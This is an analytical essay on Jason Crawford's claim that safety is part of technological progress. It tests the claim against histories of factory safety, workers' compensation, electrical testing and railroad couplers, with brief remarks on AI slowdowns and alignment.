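# The Argument That Safety Is a Form of Technological Progress, and Its Application to AI

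## What does it mean to call safety a form of progress?

Progress studies is a movement of writers and researchers who study how scientific and material progress happens and how societies can get more of it. Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen named the movement in 2019. Its members' politics vary. In Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue*, a 2024 email exchange in the magazine Asterisk, Jason Crawford counts among them libertarian advocates of growth, left-leaning "supply-side progressives" and people on the right who want more "American dynamism". Some campaign for more housing, others for better research institutions. All of them think that science, technology and economic growth are good and that the world should have more of them.

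Crawford is the movement's main writer on safety. He spent 18 years as a software engineer, engineering manager and startup founder, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile, *Jason Crawford*. He started a blog called The Roots of Progress in 2017 and turned it into a nonprofit, now the Roots of Progress Institute, in August 2021. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry, *The Roots of Progress*, lists Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund among its funders. All three also fund work on whether AI could destroy humanity, so the optimists and the worriers share some funders. According to the institute's *About*, it runs a fellowship for writers, an online forum and a yearly conference, which more than 350 people attended in 2025.

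Crawford set out his philosophy, techno-humanism, in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a series of essays that ended in October 2025. MIT Press has scheduled a revised version, *The Progress Manifesto*, for May 2027. The Manifesto defines techno-humanism as the view that science, technology and industry are good because they promote human well-being, and "not in themselves". If technology is good only so far as it serves human life, then a factory that maims its workers is a worse piece of technology than one that doesn't, however much it produces.

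Crawford thinks safety is a form of progress. In his view, the engineers who made factories, medicines and electrical goods less deadly contributed to progress just as much as the people who made them faster or cheaper. Many people instead see safety as a brake that regulators, lawyers and worriers put on inventors. If Crawford is right, someone who wants much more technology also has reason to want much more safety. This point now comes up in arguments about AI, where the people most eager to build and the people most afraid of the result tend to treat each other as opponents.

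### Crawford's argument

Crawford developed the argument in *Draft for comment* (2022), an early version of his essay "Towards a philosophy of safety". He posted the draft on the Progress Forum, the progress movement's discussion site, and published a revised version after receiving a dozen comments.

Crawford begins with the value judgment that, other things being equal, people are better off when their lives, their tools and the world they live in are safer. Progress means getting more of what makes life better, so a gain in safety is a gain in progress. Crawford thinks people miss this because they think of technical improvement in terms of speed, power, cost and efficiency, and leave out safety.

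He then gives examples from history. Some inventions had safety as their whole purpose, like the air brake for trains and the sprinkler system for buildings. Others had "safety" in their names, such as the safety lamp, the safety match, the safety razor, and the "safety bicycle", which is the modern bicycle. People also added safety features to technologies invented for other reasons. Steam engines got pressure valves, machine tools got guards, and surgeons adopted antiseptics. The process of introducing new products became safer too, for example when drug companies took up testing.

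Crawford also argues that none of this happened by itself. People have to aim at safety and build it, against natural hazards like flood and famine as much as against industrial ones. It follows, he says, that doing nothing is not automatically safe, and that a world that stopped changing could be more dangerous than one that kept going. This is true, since a society that stands still keeps its existing diseases and fires. But it also takes on no new hazards. Whether standing still is more dangerous overall depends on how bad the new hazards might be, which can't be determined from the general principle.

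The Manifesto develops the same ideas under the name solutionism. In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, Crawford uses the term to mean fully admitting a technology's problems and then working to solve them, by investigating at the first hint of trouble, measuring, and preventing or repairing the harm. He distinguishes it from techno-solutionism, the belief that every problem has a technical fix, which he calls wrong because some solutions come from law, education or culture. His example is road safety, where seat belts, air bags and divided highways helped, as did driver's education, licensing and moral campaigns against drunk driving.

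He complains specifically that the technical work of safety has gone mostly "unsung". People tell the story as though technologists cause the problems and activists and lawmakers fix them, and the two groups come to see each other as rivals. So he tells three histories in which engineers and scientists play the leading parts: the laboratory that tested early electrical goods, the toxicologists who worked out how to test drugs, and the chemists and carmakers who cleaned up car exhaust. He connects them with the physicist David Deutsch's point that every solution creates new problems, so a new problem does not cancel the advance that brought it. One should ask whether the new problem is better to have than the old one, and whether people can solve it in turn.

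### What a guard costs

In the revised 2022 essay, Crawford added that safety trades off against speed and cost, just as speed and cost trade off against each other. But people only face a trade-off once they have made all the improvements that don't require one, and new technology can improve every side of a trade-off at once. Light bulbs were brighter and more convenient than gas lamps, and less likely to start a fire.

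An example with made-up numbers shows how this works. A factory has a stamping press, a machine that punches parts out of sheet metal and sometimes catches the operator's hand. The owner can run it in several ways.

| Version of the press | Parts per hour | Injuries per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No guard, full speed | 1,000 | 20 |
| No guard, slowed down | 800 | 14 |
| Guard fitted | 800 | 5 |
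| Redesigned, with automatic feed | 1,200 | 2 |

Suppose first that nobody has invented the automatic feed. An owner who runs the press slowly and without a guard could add the guard and get the same output with nine fewer injuries. Economists would say that this owner is inside the frontier, the set of options that nobody can improve on in one respect without losing in another. Here the frontier has two members, the full-speed press and the guarded one, and choosing between them involves a trade-off. Compared with the full-speed press, the guarded one prevents 15 injuries over 100,000 hours but makes 20 million fewer parts, or about 1.3 million for each injury prevented.

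With an automatic feed, the operator's hands no longer go near the punch and the machine can run without pausing for them, so neither of the old options makes sense any more. Crawford means this kind of change when he says that technology pushes the frontier outward, and the light bulb suggests that it does happen.

The press example also includes a delay that the light bulb example hides. Until somebody designs the automatic feed, the owner has to run the press in one of the old ways, and workers get hurt or parts go unmade. Knowing that a better press will come some day doesn't help the owner choose between the old ways, or settle who will design the better press and who will pay for it. An owner who earns more by running the press at full speed may be able to afford the design sooner, while one who has to pay for every injury may be more eager to commission it.

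A technology can become safer per use while causing more harm in total. Suppose the redesigned press makes parts so cheap that factories run it for twenty times as many hours. Each hour is ten times safer than before, but total injuries double, from 20 to 40. Road deaths have followed the same pattern. Crawford cites a fatality rate per vehicle some twenty times higher in 1913 than now. That is a huge improvement in the car, but the number of cars has grown by far more than twenty times, and more people die on American roads today than did then. He would presumably reply that people also get far more out of driving, and that by a humanist standard this benefit should count. It should, but his argument starts by treating safer technology and a safer world as both plainly good, without asking what happens when the first doesn't produce the second.

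### "There is no such tradeoff"

Three years after adding trade-offs to the essay, Crawford seems to take them back. He writes in the book that solutionism does not mean giving up some progress to get some health and safety: "There is no such tradeoff". This appears to contradict the essay, and his wording adds to that impression. In 2022 he changed the draft's description of safety from a "part" of progress to a "dimension" of it, but in the book he goes back to "part".

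He reconciles them near the end of the chapter. Companies would bring drugs to market faster if they didn't test them, so speed does trade off against safety. But releasing drugs faster is not the same as progress. People want health, and they give up some speed for some safety because the combination makes them healthier.

The press's owner needs a way to score the options that counts both parts and injuries. If the score is the number of parts made in 100,000 hours, minus two million for each injury, the full-speed press scores 60 million and the guarded press 70 million. Fitting the guard is therefore progress, even though it reduces output. Safety trades off against output but not against the score, because each injury prevented adds two million to the score.

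That makes the two texts consistent, but it also weakens the claim. If an injury counts as one million parts instead of two million, the full-speed press scores 80 million against 75 million for the guarded one, and the guard is a step backward. Safety is part of progress in both scores, which differ only in the weight given to an injury. An enthusiast and a worrier who both accept Crawford's definition agree on what goes into the sum, but they can disagree about that weight as bitterly as before.

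I think Crawford knows this, since he says that people get the balance wrong in both directions. He thinks that airport screening and ethics review of research aren't worth the burden they impose, but that laboratories may be doing too little to contain dangerous pathogens. He gives reasons for these errors. A plane crash is visible, while the extra road deaths of people who avoid airports are not, and the public blames a regulator more for approving a harmful drug than for blocking a useful one. He doesn't have a method for deciding how much to give up for safety, and perhaps nobody does.

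He ends his 2022 argument by saying that we can and must have "both safety and progress". That only makes sense if they are two separate things, which is the usage he is arguing against.

The sharpest objection on the forum was to the word "goal". The draft had called safety a goal of progress. One commenter replied that safety is no more a goal of progress than a seat belt is a goal of fast transportation, and that it is instead one method of getting progress, by cutting risks and errors. The comparison is a bit unfair, because a seat belt is a device and safety is its purpose, and travelers value arriving alive for its own sake. A better, related objection is that people don't travel in order to be safe, since staying at home would be safer. They set out to do something else and want to survive doing it, so safety looks more like a condition on their plans than one of their goals.

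If safety is a condition, the press owner has to meet a limit, say six injuries per 100,000 hours. The full-speed press breaks the limit, and no amount of output makes up for that. The guarded press meets it, so the owner goes back to thinking about output. With a score, enough extra parts can always make up for another injured hand, and a further drop in injuries always counts for something. In any single decision, an owner could choose a limit and a weight for injuries that lead to the same press. The results can differ when the options change, because an owner with a fixed limit uses all the benefit of a better machine to raise output, while an owner with a score divides it between output and safety.

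Falling accident rates in rich countries are easier to explain if we treat safety as a score, or at least as a limit that people keep tightening as they get richer and safer. Crawford expects them to tighten it, because it makes sense to tolerate less risk as the background level falls. For the worst dangers, though, he seems to favor a limit. With catastrophic risks, he told a commenter, "you can't afford to have an error". These include existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Putting a price on each injury is of little use when the harm would be human extinction.

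The same commenter also raised diminishing returns. Crawford had written in the draft that there was no reason to stop improving safety so long as any risk remained, and the commenter replied that this is how societies end up with useless regulation and disastrous environmental reviews. In the published essay, Crawford says only that there is more progress to be made while risk remains, which is easier to defend. Another reader brought up weapons. A tank protects one side by killing people on the other, so a claim about safety has to specify whose safety it means. The press raises the same problem in a milder form if the factory's fumes reach the neighbors.

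### Four ways to make a press safer

One way to make an activity safer is safety engineering, which means changing equipment, procedures or training so that the same activity does less harm. For example, injuries on a stamping press might fall by half because someone fitted a guard, wired the press to come down only when both of the operator's hands are on buttons, or trained the operators better.

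The owner may instead have bought the guard because a court or an insurer had started to charge for crushed hands. An incentive, in this sense, is liability or insurance that makes harm costly to those able to prevent it. Crawford's example is workers' compensation laws. Or the legislature may have required guards by law and sent an inspector. A mandate is a legal duty to meet a safety standard or pass a test while the activity goes on. Finally, the owner may have shut the press down, run it more slowly, or put off buying one until somebody built a safer model. This is restraint, which means not doing, delaying or capping an activity because it is dangerous.

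Crawford's histories contain all of these, though he doesn't sort them this way. In *No silver bullet*, a later Roots of Progress essay on city fires, he credits better pumps and hydrants, professional fire departments, telegraph and telephone alarms, sprinklers, product testing and building codes. He expects AI to become safe in the same gradual and layered way. He also mentions restraint when he explains the word "curfew", which comes from the French for "cover the fire". Medieval towns made people cover their hearths after a certain hour. Families had kept fires burning overnight because lighting a new one was hard until matches were invented. The towns imposed restraint while the danger had no technical solution, and matches later made the restraint unnecessary. This one example doesn't show how often that happens.

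Dividing the credit among the causes is harder than naming them, because they work through one another. An insurance premium or a law can make a punch press safer only by getting the owner to do something, such as buy a guard. So when a press has become safer while still running at full speed, the explanation will always include engineering (or training, which counts as engineering here), whatever prompted the change. The claim that engineering made the press safer is therefore true of nearly every case that doesn't involve restraint, almost by definition.

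Car exhaust, which Crawford discusses at length, is a good case to test this on. The French-born engineer Eugene Houdry had helped develop oil refining with catalysts, which are substances that make other chemicals react without being used up. In a 1954 talk on air pollution, he showed a small box of ceramic rods, coated with platinum and aluminum, that turned combustible gases into carbon dioxide and water. He said he was confident that engineers could get rid of smog "if we want to". Catalytic converters became standard on new American cars in 1975.

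In the 1960s, California and then the federal government passed laws requiring large cuts in emissions, which, according to Crawford, pushed the car companies into intense research. They caught the vapors leaking from the crankcase and the fuel tank, and recirculated exhaust gas to cool the combustion. General Motors built two steam cars, which got less than about 10 miles to the gallon and took minutes to warm up, and retired them after an exhibition in 1969. None of this met the standard set for the 1975 model year, but the converter did, once engineers had found metals that would last (platinum, palladium and rhodium) and ways to spread a thin layer of them over a ceramic that could survive the heat and shaking of an exhaust pipe. From 1981, a version with an oxygen sensor and a computer adjusting the fuel also reduced nitrogen oxides. By the early 1980s, emissions of nitrogen oxides were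 down 76 percent from 1960s levels, and hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were down 96 percent.

Cleaner car exhaust required both the engineers and the law. Legislators could not have designed a catalytic converter, and without the law engineers had little reason to finish developing one. Buyers will pay for a toaster that won't set fire to their own kitchen, but cleaner exhaust mostly benefits strangers. A driver who paid for a converter in 1965 would have breathed the same air as before, because the smog came from everybody else's car. The credit can't be split into percentages, just as a rectangle's area can't be split between its width and its height. For any gain in safety, a historian can still usefully ask what people changed and what made them change it.

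In Crawford's own version of the argument, "activists and governments" can help once a problem has appeared, as with the Clean Air Act, but preventing problems in advance falls to the researchers at the frontier. I would put less weight on the second claim. His main example of prevention is the early work on recombinant DNA, where the scientists' first step was to restrain their own research by voluntarily halting certain experiments until they had agreed on safety procedures.

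### Three claims

People use the slogan that safety is progress to make at least three claims, and an argument about one often turns into an argument about another.

The definitional claim is that improvements in safety count as progress, which is almost undeniable for anyone who measures progress by human well-being. The historical claim is that most gains in people's safety came from engineering. The practical claim is that societies should therefore not slow a technology down for the sake of safety.

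A person can accept Crawford's definition without accepting the historical claim. If every gain in a country's safety had come from bans, and no engineer had ever made anything less dangerous, its citizens would still be safer, and by that definition this would still be progress. Finding out whether the real world is like that requires evidence from factories, aircraft and medicines.

The definition doesn't establish the practical claim either. A delay that prevents enough harm raises the score just as the guard on the press does, so the definition alone doesn't rule out even a pause. The historical claim, even if true, would support the practical one only if the next technology resembles the old ones. Boilers and cars failed often and killed people, but in numbers small enough for a society to survive and learn from the failures.

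Crawford holds the definitional claim firmly and the historical one in a mild form, giving law, education and campaigning part of the credit. He opposes banning broad areas of research or slowing progress in general, but accepts bans that are narrow or temporary. In the discussion of his essay, Adam Thierer, who wrote *Permissionless Innovation*, came closest to a stronger view. He recommended the work of the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that people become safer by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them, and that making new trials harder keeps old hazards in place. This is a serious argument against restraint, but it rests on learning from error, and it applies whether engineers or lawmakers make the corrections. Crawford largely agreed with it but made an exception for catastrophes.

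With AI, the practical claim is more specifically about slowdowns, meaning restraint applied to a whole field, such as a general pause or a speed limit on developing the most advanced systems. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" and spread the approach to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The engineering alternative is mostly work on alignment, which aims to get an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists "safety progress" and "capability restraint" as separate factors in building advanced AI safely. This distinction is useful here because it lets someone want both, without treating a gain in one as a reason to give up the other.

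Differential technological development falls between them. It combines speeding up protective technologies with a form of restraint, holding back dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. For pandemics, that might mean getting wastewater monitoring and fast vaccine production into place before better tools for engineering viruses. Crawford supports the idea but says people praise it in the abstract far more often than they work out what to do in a given field.

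An exchange about nuclear power in the comments on the draft showed how little the definition settles. A commenter pointed out that governments never banned nuclear engineering but regulated it heavily, which slowed both nuclear power and the spread of nuclear weapons. Crawford answered that in the United States the regulation had amounted to a ban. Without it, he thought, there would be plenty of cheap, clean power, and he doubted that many more countries would have the bomb. Both wanted cheap power and fewer bombs, but they disagreed about what the regulation had done.

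## What made factories and electrical appliances safer?

American factories went from very dangerous to much safer within about a generation, so they are a good test of whether engineering produced most of the gains in safety. Crawford tells their history in *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, a Roots of Progress essay that relies mostly on *Safety First* by Mark Aldrich, an economist who had once investigated workplaces for the federal government.

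He begins with a death in a steel mill in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The reformer Crystal Eastman, who recorded the case and changed the workers' names, called the boy Angelo Guira. He started at sixteen, and his job was to pull a lever that tipped red-hot pipes out of a trough and onto a cooling bed. About a year later, a second pipe came down before he had tipped the first, struck it, and drove it through his body. He had been sitting down, which the night foreman allowed, though the day foreman had told him it was dangerous. The company fitted a guard plate after he died.

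A metal plate, or one rule that both foremen enforced, would probably have saved him, and neither required new science. A history of factory safety therefore has to explain why companies didn't take even such simple steps, and what changed their minds.

### Blaming the worker

Factories brought hazards that workshops didn't have. Belts and shafts, mostly uncovered, carried power from a central engine to each machine and could catch a sleeve or a hand. Cranes dropped loads, boilers burst, and furnaces gave off gas that suffocated people. Aldrich found that in the United States between 1869 and 1927, each extra horsepower per worker was associated with an injury rate up to 3 percent higher.

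Managers and workers thought that each man should look after his own safety. The idea came from the craft workshop, where it made sense because a man with a chisel mostly endangered himself. In a factory, though, someone could start a machine without knowing a repairman was working on it. People still blamed such accidents on "carelessness", so they had little reason to look for a cause they could fix.

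The law took much the same view. An injured worker had to sue and show that the employer had been negligent. Even then, the economic historian Price Fishback explains, the employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had known the danger when he took the job (assumption of risk), that another employee had caused the accident (the fellow-servant rule), or that the worker had been careless himself (contributory negligence). A lawyer for Guira's mill could have tried all three defenses, since the boy knew the pipes were dangerous, the welder may have sent the second one too soon, and the boy was sitting down.

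Crawford cites an estimate that only one in eight workers who sued got any money. Most cases never reached court, and workers and their families did slightly better in settlements. About half the families of men who died at work received something, on average around a year's income. Counting the families who got nothing, a death cost the employer about half a year's wages on average.

Eastman's *Work-Accidents and the Law* (1910) covered every work death in Allegheny County, and every accident that put a worker in the hospital, from July 1906 through June 1907. She counted 526 deaths, 195 of them in steel mills. Cranes caused 42 of the steel deaths, railroads in the steel yards 31, and explosions of hot metal 22. She interviewed workers, foremen, superintendents and the families of the dead, and concluded that the employer's will mattered most in preventing accidents, including those the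 employer had not directly caused. She blamed missing guards, poor inspection, poor training, long hours and the speed that companies demanded.

### Making accidents expensive

Workers' compensation replaced the lawsuits. The employer pays a set amount for nearly every injury on the job, whoever was at fault, and the worker gives up the right to sue. Germany adopted it in 1884 and Britain in 1897. Forty-three American states followed between 1911 and 1921, according to Fishback and Kantor's *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (2000).

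New Jersey's 1911 law gave a dead worker's family 45 percent of his wage for up to 300 weeks. For a man on the average wage, that was worth about $1,840 at the time of the accident, or two and a half years' income. In most states, the payment was worth between two and eight years' income. Employers had previously paid about half a year's wages on average for a death, so a death now cost them four to sixteen times as much.

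Suppose a hazard killed one worker every ten years. At the average wage of 1911, it would have cost the employer about $39 a year under the old law and $184 a year under New Jersey's new one. An employer who cared only about money would have turned down a safety guard costing $100 a year before the new law and bought it afterward.

Fishback and Kantor found that nonunion workers in coal and lumber paid for part of the new benefits through lower wages. Employers still had a reason to prevent accidents, because each one they prevented saved them a payment. Crawford thinks that removing fault from the system mattered as much as making accidents more expensive for employers. Under the old law, a company could save money either by preventing accidents or by winning lawsuits, but once it had to pay regardless of blame, it could save money only by preventing accidents.

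### What the safety engineers did

Companies responded by setting up safety departments and hiring engineers to run them. Crawford emphasizes that preventing injuries became somebody's full-time job. These engineers formed a profession and came to suspect that almost every accident was avoidable, though their predecessors had thought most accidents were unavoidable.

Engineers at a few large companies put guards over moving parts, then fitted locks so that a machine wouldn't start unless its guard was in place. They added a reverse gear to machines that jammed, so that nobody had to reach in to clear them. They made power levers that pulled outward to start, so that a worker who bumped into one turned the machine off. At Ford, engineers redesigned tools and gave the blueprints to the toolmakers. Other companies began to prefer tools with safety features, and eventually buyers couldn't get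 a machine without a guard. As a result, the safer designs reached shops that had never hired an engineer.

Engineers also changed how people worked. At one steel company, workers in their first month got hurt twelve times as often as the average employee, which was a strong reason to train new workers. Aldrich lists safe ways to pile materials, climb down a ladder, sharpen a knife and feed a saw. Companies put ordinary workers on the committees that investigated accidents. Insurers sent inspectors, published pamphlets and did their own safety research.

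Electric motors may fit Crawford's argument better than anything the safety departments did. Once each machine could have its own motor, factories got rid of the belts and shafts that caught people's clothes and hair, and could arrange machines in whatever order suited the work. This both raised output and reduced injuries. In an encyclopedia article on American workplace safety, Aldrich treats such changes in technology as largely independent of the safety movement.

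Crawford also argues that managers led the movement and that workers were "remarkably unconcerned". Of more than 50,000 strikes in the building and coal trades in the 1880s and 1890s, only eleven were directly about safety. At least six coal strikes opposed safety measures, and five of those were against a new safety lamp. Workers disliked losing control over how they did their jobs, and some thought caution was unmanly. He concludes that safety will "rarely if ever" come from the bottom up.

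The strikes are weak evidence for so broad a conclusion. Workers also took their complaints to the legislature. MacLaury, in *Government Regulation of Workers' Safety and Health, 1877-1917*, says that the early pressure for government action came mainly from labor groups, whose campaign produced factory laws across the industrial North, starting with Massachusetts in 1877. John Mitchell, the president of the mineworkers' union, said that workers wanted prevention more than compensation. Unions doubted that employers would provide it unless the law made them.

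### How far injuries fell

Aldrich's book gives these injury rates, which Crawford reproduces.

| Industry or company | Fall | Injuries per million hours, start | Injuries per million hours, end | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont (chemicals) | 96% | 43.2 | 1.9 | 1912–1937 |
| Portland cement | 96% | 97.0 | 4.3 | 1909–1939 |
| Steel | 88% | 80.8 | 9.7 | 1907–1939 |
| Paper and pulp | 67% | 46.3 | 15.2 | 1920–1939 |

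The injury rate in manufacturing as a whole fell by 38 percent between 1926 and 1939, from 24.2 to 14.9 injuries per million hours worked. Part of the decline came from shorter hours and from lower turnover, which meant that fewer workers were new to their jobs. Aldrich adjusted for both and estimated that safety technology and practices alone cut the rate by 3.7 percent a year from 1926 to 1945.

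A cut of 3.7 percent a year compounds to about half over 19 years, so safety work would have halved injuries if everything else had stayed the same. But the actual rate in 1945 was 18.6, only 23 percent below the 1926 rate, because wartime factories ran at their limit and took on many new workers. If Aldrich's estimate is right, changes other than safety work would by themselves have raised injuries by more than half. The rate then fell to 12.0 in 1960 but was back up to 15.2 in 1970, slightly higher than in 1939. Safety engineers were still at work, but a booming economy could cancel much of what they gained.

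According to Crawford, deaths on the job in iron and steel fell 88 percent, from about 220 per 100,000 full-time workers in 1907 to 26.3 in 2019. The two figures probably don't describe the same work. The 2019 figure matches the Bureau of Labor Statistics rate for structural iron and steel workers, who put up the frames of buildings rather than work in steel mills. Aldrich's figures for steelmaking are more reliable, and show deaths falling from 0.40 per million hours in 1910–1913 to 0.13 in 1937–1939. At 2,000 hours a year, 0.13 comes to 26 deaths per 100,000 workers, so the mills had reached Crawford's modern figure before the Second World War.

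### The toaster that caught fire in six minutes

Electrical goods, which endangered customers rather than workers, became safer by a different route. People had welcomed electricity partly because it would replace open flames, but at first it made fires more likely. Insurers lost heavily on buildings they had thought safe, and some suspected arson. By the early 1890s they had traced the fires to exposed wiring and badly made appliances.

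One insurance executive remembered that petroleum had also caused terrible fires when it was new, until people understood it well enough to write rules for using it. He proposed doing the same for electricity, starting with what was already known. Fire insurance companies sponsored a technical organization, Underwriters Laboratories, to work out the rules and test products against them.

Its staff measured the copper, rubber and cotton in electrical wire, bent and stretched the wire, and put it in water to see whether current leaked out. They checked that an electric stove shut itself off at the set temperature. They also tested for misuse, including by "mischievous boys" who might push small objects into a machine. One manufacturer planned to sell a toaster for ten cents, a few dollars in today's money. The testers set it on a pine board with a square of asbestos in place of the bread, and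 within six minutes flames surrounded the toaster. To test building materials, they burned columns in a furnace while a hydraulic ram pressed down on them to imitate the weight of the floors above.

Insurers had good reason to pay for this, because they paid for fire damage. Manufacturers had less reason, since shoppers couldn't see the insulation inside a toaster and might well have bought a cheaper one. But buyers learned to trust the laboratory's label and would pay considerably more for goods that carried it, Crawford writes, so manufacturers were willing to pay for the tests. To keep the label trustworthy, the laboratory also tested products bought on the open market and inspected hundreds of factories, giving them grades and demerits. By 1923 it had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance and was labeling over half a billion items a year.

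These totals measure how much testing people did, but not how many fires it prevented. Crawford points out that arson now starts more fires than appliances or electronics do, but he doesn't give fire rates from before and after the laboratory opened, so the laboratory's share of the improvement is unknown. The arrangement is still a good example of a financial incentive to test products for safety. Insurers stood to lose money, so they paid people to find out which products were dangerous, and the label let buyers use the results. Crawford describes no role for the law in this arrangement, which is one reason some writers want to copy it for AI.

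### Did the compensation laws do it?

Crawford gives workers' compensation most of the credit for safer factories. He calls it a classic case of putting a price on a harm and letting the market reduce it. Injuries fell after the laws passed, but so much else changed in those years that the timing is only weak evidence that the laws were the cause. States adopted the laws in different years, so economists can compare states that had them with states that didn't yet. Fishback and Kantor review the results.

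In a 1976 study, Chelius counted deaths from machinery, excluding motor vehicles, in twenty-six states from 1900 to 1940. About 87 percent of these deaths happened at work. He found that compensation laws reduced them, even after he allowed for each state's safety regulations. Buffum reanalyzed the same data in 1992 with more controls, such as how many workers belonged to unions or worked in large firms. In his preferred comparisons the reduction was smaller, and he couldn't rule out that it was due to chance. The data are also crude, because Chelius divided deaths by each state's whole labor force, which is a poor measure of how long people spent near dangerous machines.

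In coal mining, the effect was the opposite. Fishback studied the twenty-three leading coal states from 1903 to 1930 and found that death rates were 28 percent higher where a compensation law was in force, after controlling for state mining rules, the price of coal, the use of cutting machines and strikes. Buffum, using his own, slightly different sample, found they were 19 percent higher. Better reporting may explain some of the increase, but deaths are hard to hide, and Fishback and Kantor doubt that it explains all of it.

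They think miners took more risks under the new law. A miner was paid by the ton and usually worked in a separate room deep underground, where he could stop to set new props under the roof or finish loading his car first. Under the old law, a miner hurt by a falling roof was likely to get little or nothing, since the company would say he had been careless. Under the new law, he knew he would be paid something if he was hurt, and he earned more by hurrying. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take less care when somebody else bears part of the loss. A company could have prevented it only by sending supervisors around the rooms constantly, which would have cost more than paying the claims. A mine foreman might need a whole day to visit sixty men, whereas a factory foreman could do it in perhaps two hours and could watch the floor from a catwalk.

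Fishback and Kantor say the miners were "certainly not" worse off, because they chose to trade some safety for higher pay. That assumes the miners judged the danger correctly. Crawford argues that workers resisted guards and goggles because people judge rare disasters badly. If he is right, some of these miners made a bad trade.

The coal result limits Crawford's claim without overturning it. An incentive makes people safer when it falls on somebody who can prevent the harm cheaply. Factory owners could put guards on their machines, but mine owners couldn't prevent every roof fall. Aldrich's account of small companies is consistent with this. They improved less than large ones, and their insurance premiums were about the same whether they had many accidents or few, so compensation gave them little reason to improve. They also had less money for engineers, so the premiums may not be the whole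 explanation.

Some large companies began safety programs before the laws were passed. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas*, a chapter of MacLaury's history, reports that U.S. Steel's voluntary program cut its accident rate by 43 percent in a few years. Inland Steel reported a cut of 55 percent, and Jones and Laughlin one of 71 percent. These firms had public reputations to protect and feared large jury awards. The Department doubts that the later insurance discounts made much difference, because premiums were so low that a company with a good record paid almost as much as one with a bad record. It thinks insurers' inspectors did more by visiting factories and helping employers remove hazards. Even so, it concludes that compensation did perhaps more than any other state law to make employers think about prevention.

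Ontario offers another comparison because it tried inspection before compensation. In *Improving Workplace Safety in the Ontario Manufacturing Industry, 1914–1939*, the economic historian Javier Silvestre found that an 1884 factory law introducing government inspectors failed to reduce accidents. Deaths per worker held steady until about 1900 and then rose. The province passed a workers' compensation law in 1914, and the death rate began a lasting fall after 1918. Silvestre concluded that electrification, shorter hours, better medicine and a shift toward safer industries couldn't fully explain the fall.

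Unlike most American employers, Ontario's also formed safety associations, one for each industry, which wrote rules and hired inspectors with money from the compensation fund. By 1939 the main federation had sixteen of them. Like the government inspectors before them, the associations' inspectors mostly taught and persuaded, but factory owners now let them in willingly because fewer accidents meant lower costs. The province's compensation board could charge a higher rate to factories that ignored them. Deaths and permanent disabilities fell, but temporary injuries stayed about level through the 1920s. Silvestre's study covers only one province and has no comparison group, so it can't settle how much difference the law made, though the timing supports Crawford.

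### Couplers and inspectors

Railroad workers got a mandate instead. To join two freight cars, a brakeman had to step between them while they were moving and guide a metal link into place by hand. To stop a train, men walked along the tops of the cars and turned the brakes by hand. According to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), railroad men judged a brakeman's experience by how many fingers he had lost.

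The inventions came first. George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869, and by 1880 railroads had put his automatic version on 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. He adapted it for long freight trains in about 1887, around the time Eli Janney developed a coupler that locked by itself. The new equipment also made railroads more productive, and they began to install it after 1888. But a railroad's cars traveled over other companies' lines, and a new coupler was much less useful when the next car had an old one that didn't fit it.

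In 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required automatic couplers on cars in interstate trade and enough power brakes on each train for the engineer to control it. The railroads had generally opposed such laws because of the cost. The deadline was the start of 1898, but regulators granted extensions until August 1900. The rates below come from McDonald's counts of trainmen who were killed or injured while coupling and uncoupling cars.

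| Year | Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | Injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1895 | 1.20 | 38.5 |
| 1899 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1902 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1908 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

Both rates were already falling before the railroads had to comply, as one would expect if the railroads were replacing equipment anyway. But the injury rate fell by more than 60 percent in the three years around the final deadline, and that timing is hard to explain without the law. As a rough comparison, coupling deaths per trainman fell by 21 percent in Britain between 1889 and 1901 and by 55 percent in the United States. American trainmen's deaths from all causes fell by only 14 percent, since Congress had required remedies for the hazards it could identify and the others remained.

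The Act also gave railroads an incentive to comply. If illegal equipment injured a worker, the railroad could no longer claim that he had accepted the risk by staying in the job. This removed one of the three old defenses against injury suits, nearly two decades before most states passed workers' compensation laws.

Historians disagree about how effective the early factory inspectors were. MacLaury credits them with "significant improvements", while Crawford and Silvestre think they achieved little. Crawford says that American states typically had fewer than one inspector for every thousand shops, and that juries often acquitted the manufacturers. Aldrich adds that legislators found it nearly impossible to write rules that were specific enough to enforce but also suited every factory, and that new machines soon made the rules obsolete. Fishback (2006), in *The Irony of Reform*, found that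 large coal companies pressed for rules that inspectors enforced more against miners than against managers. In 1911 Wisconsin tried to keep its rules up to date by letting a commission write and revise them without going back to the legislature, and by 1936 most state regulation worked that way.

The evidence on modern inspections is much better, because regulators chose some of the workplaces by lottery. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent in the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The range of uncertainty for the fall in injuries was wide, from 2 to 18 percent. Inspected firms were no more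 likely to cut jobs, lose sales or close. The 9.4 percent fall is about what Aldrich's safety engineers achieved in two and a half years.

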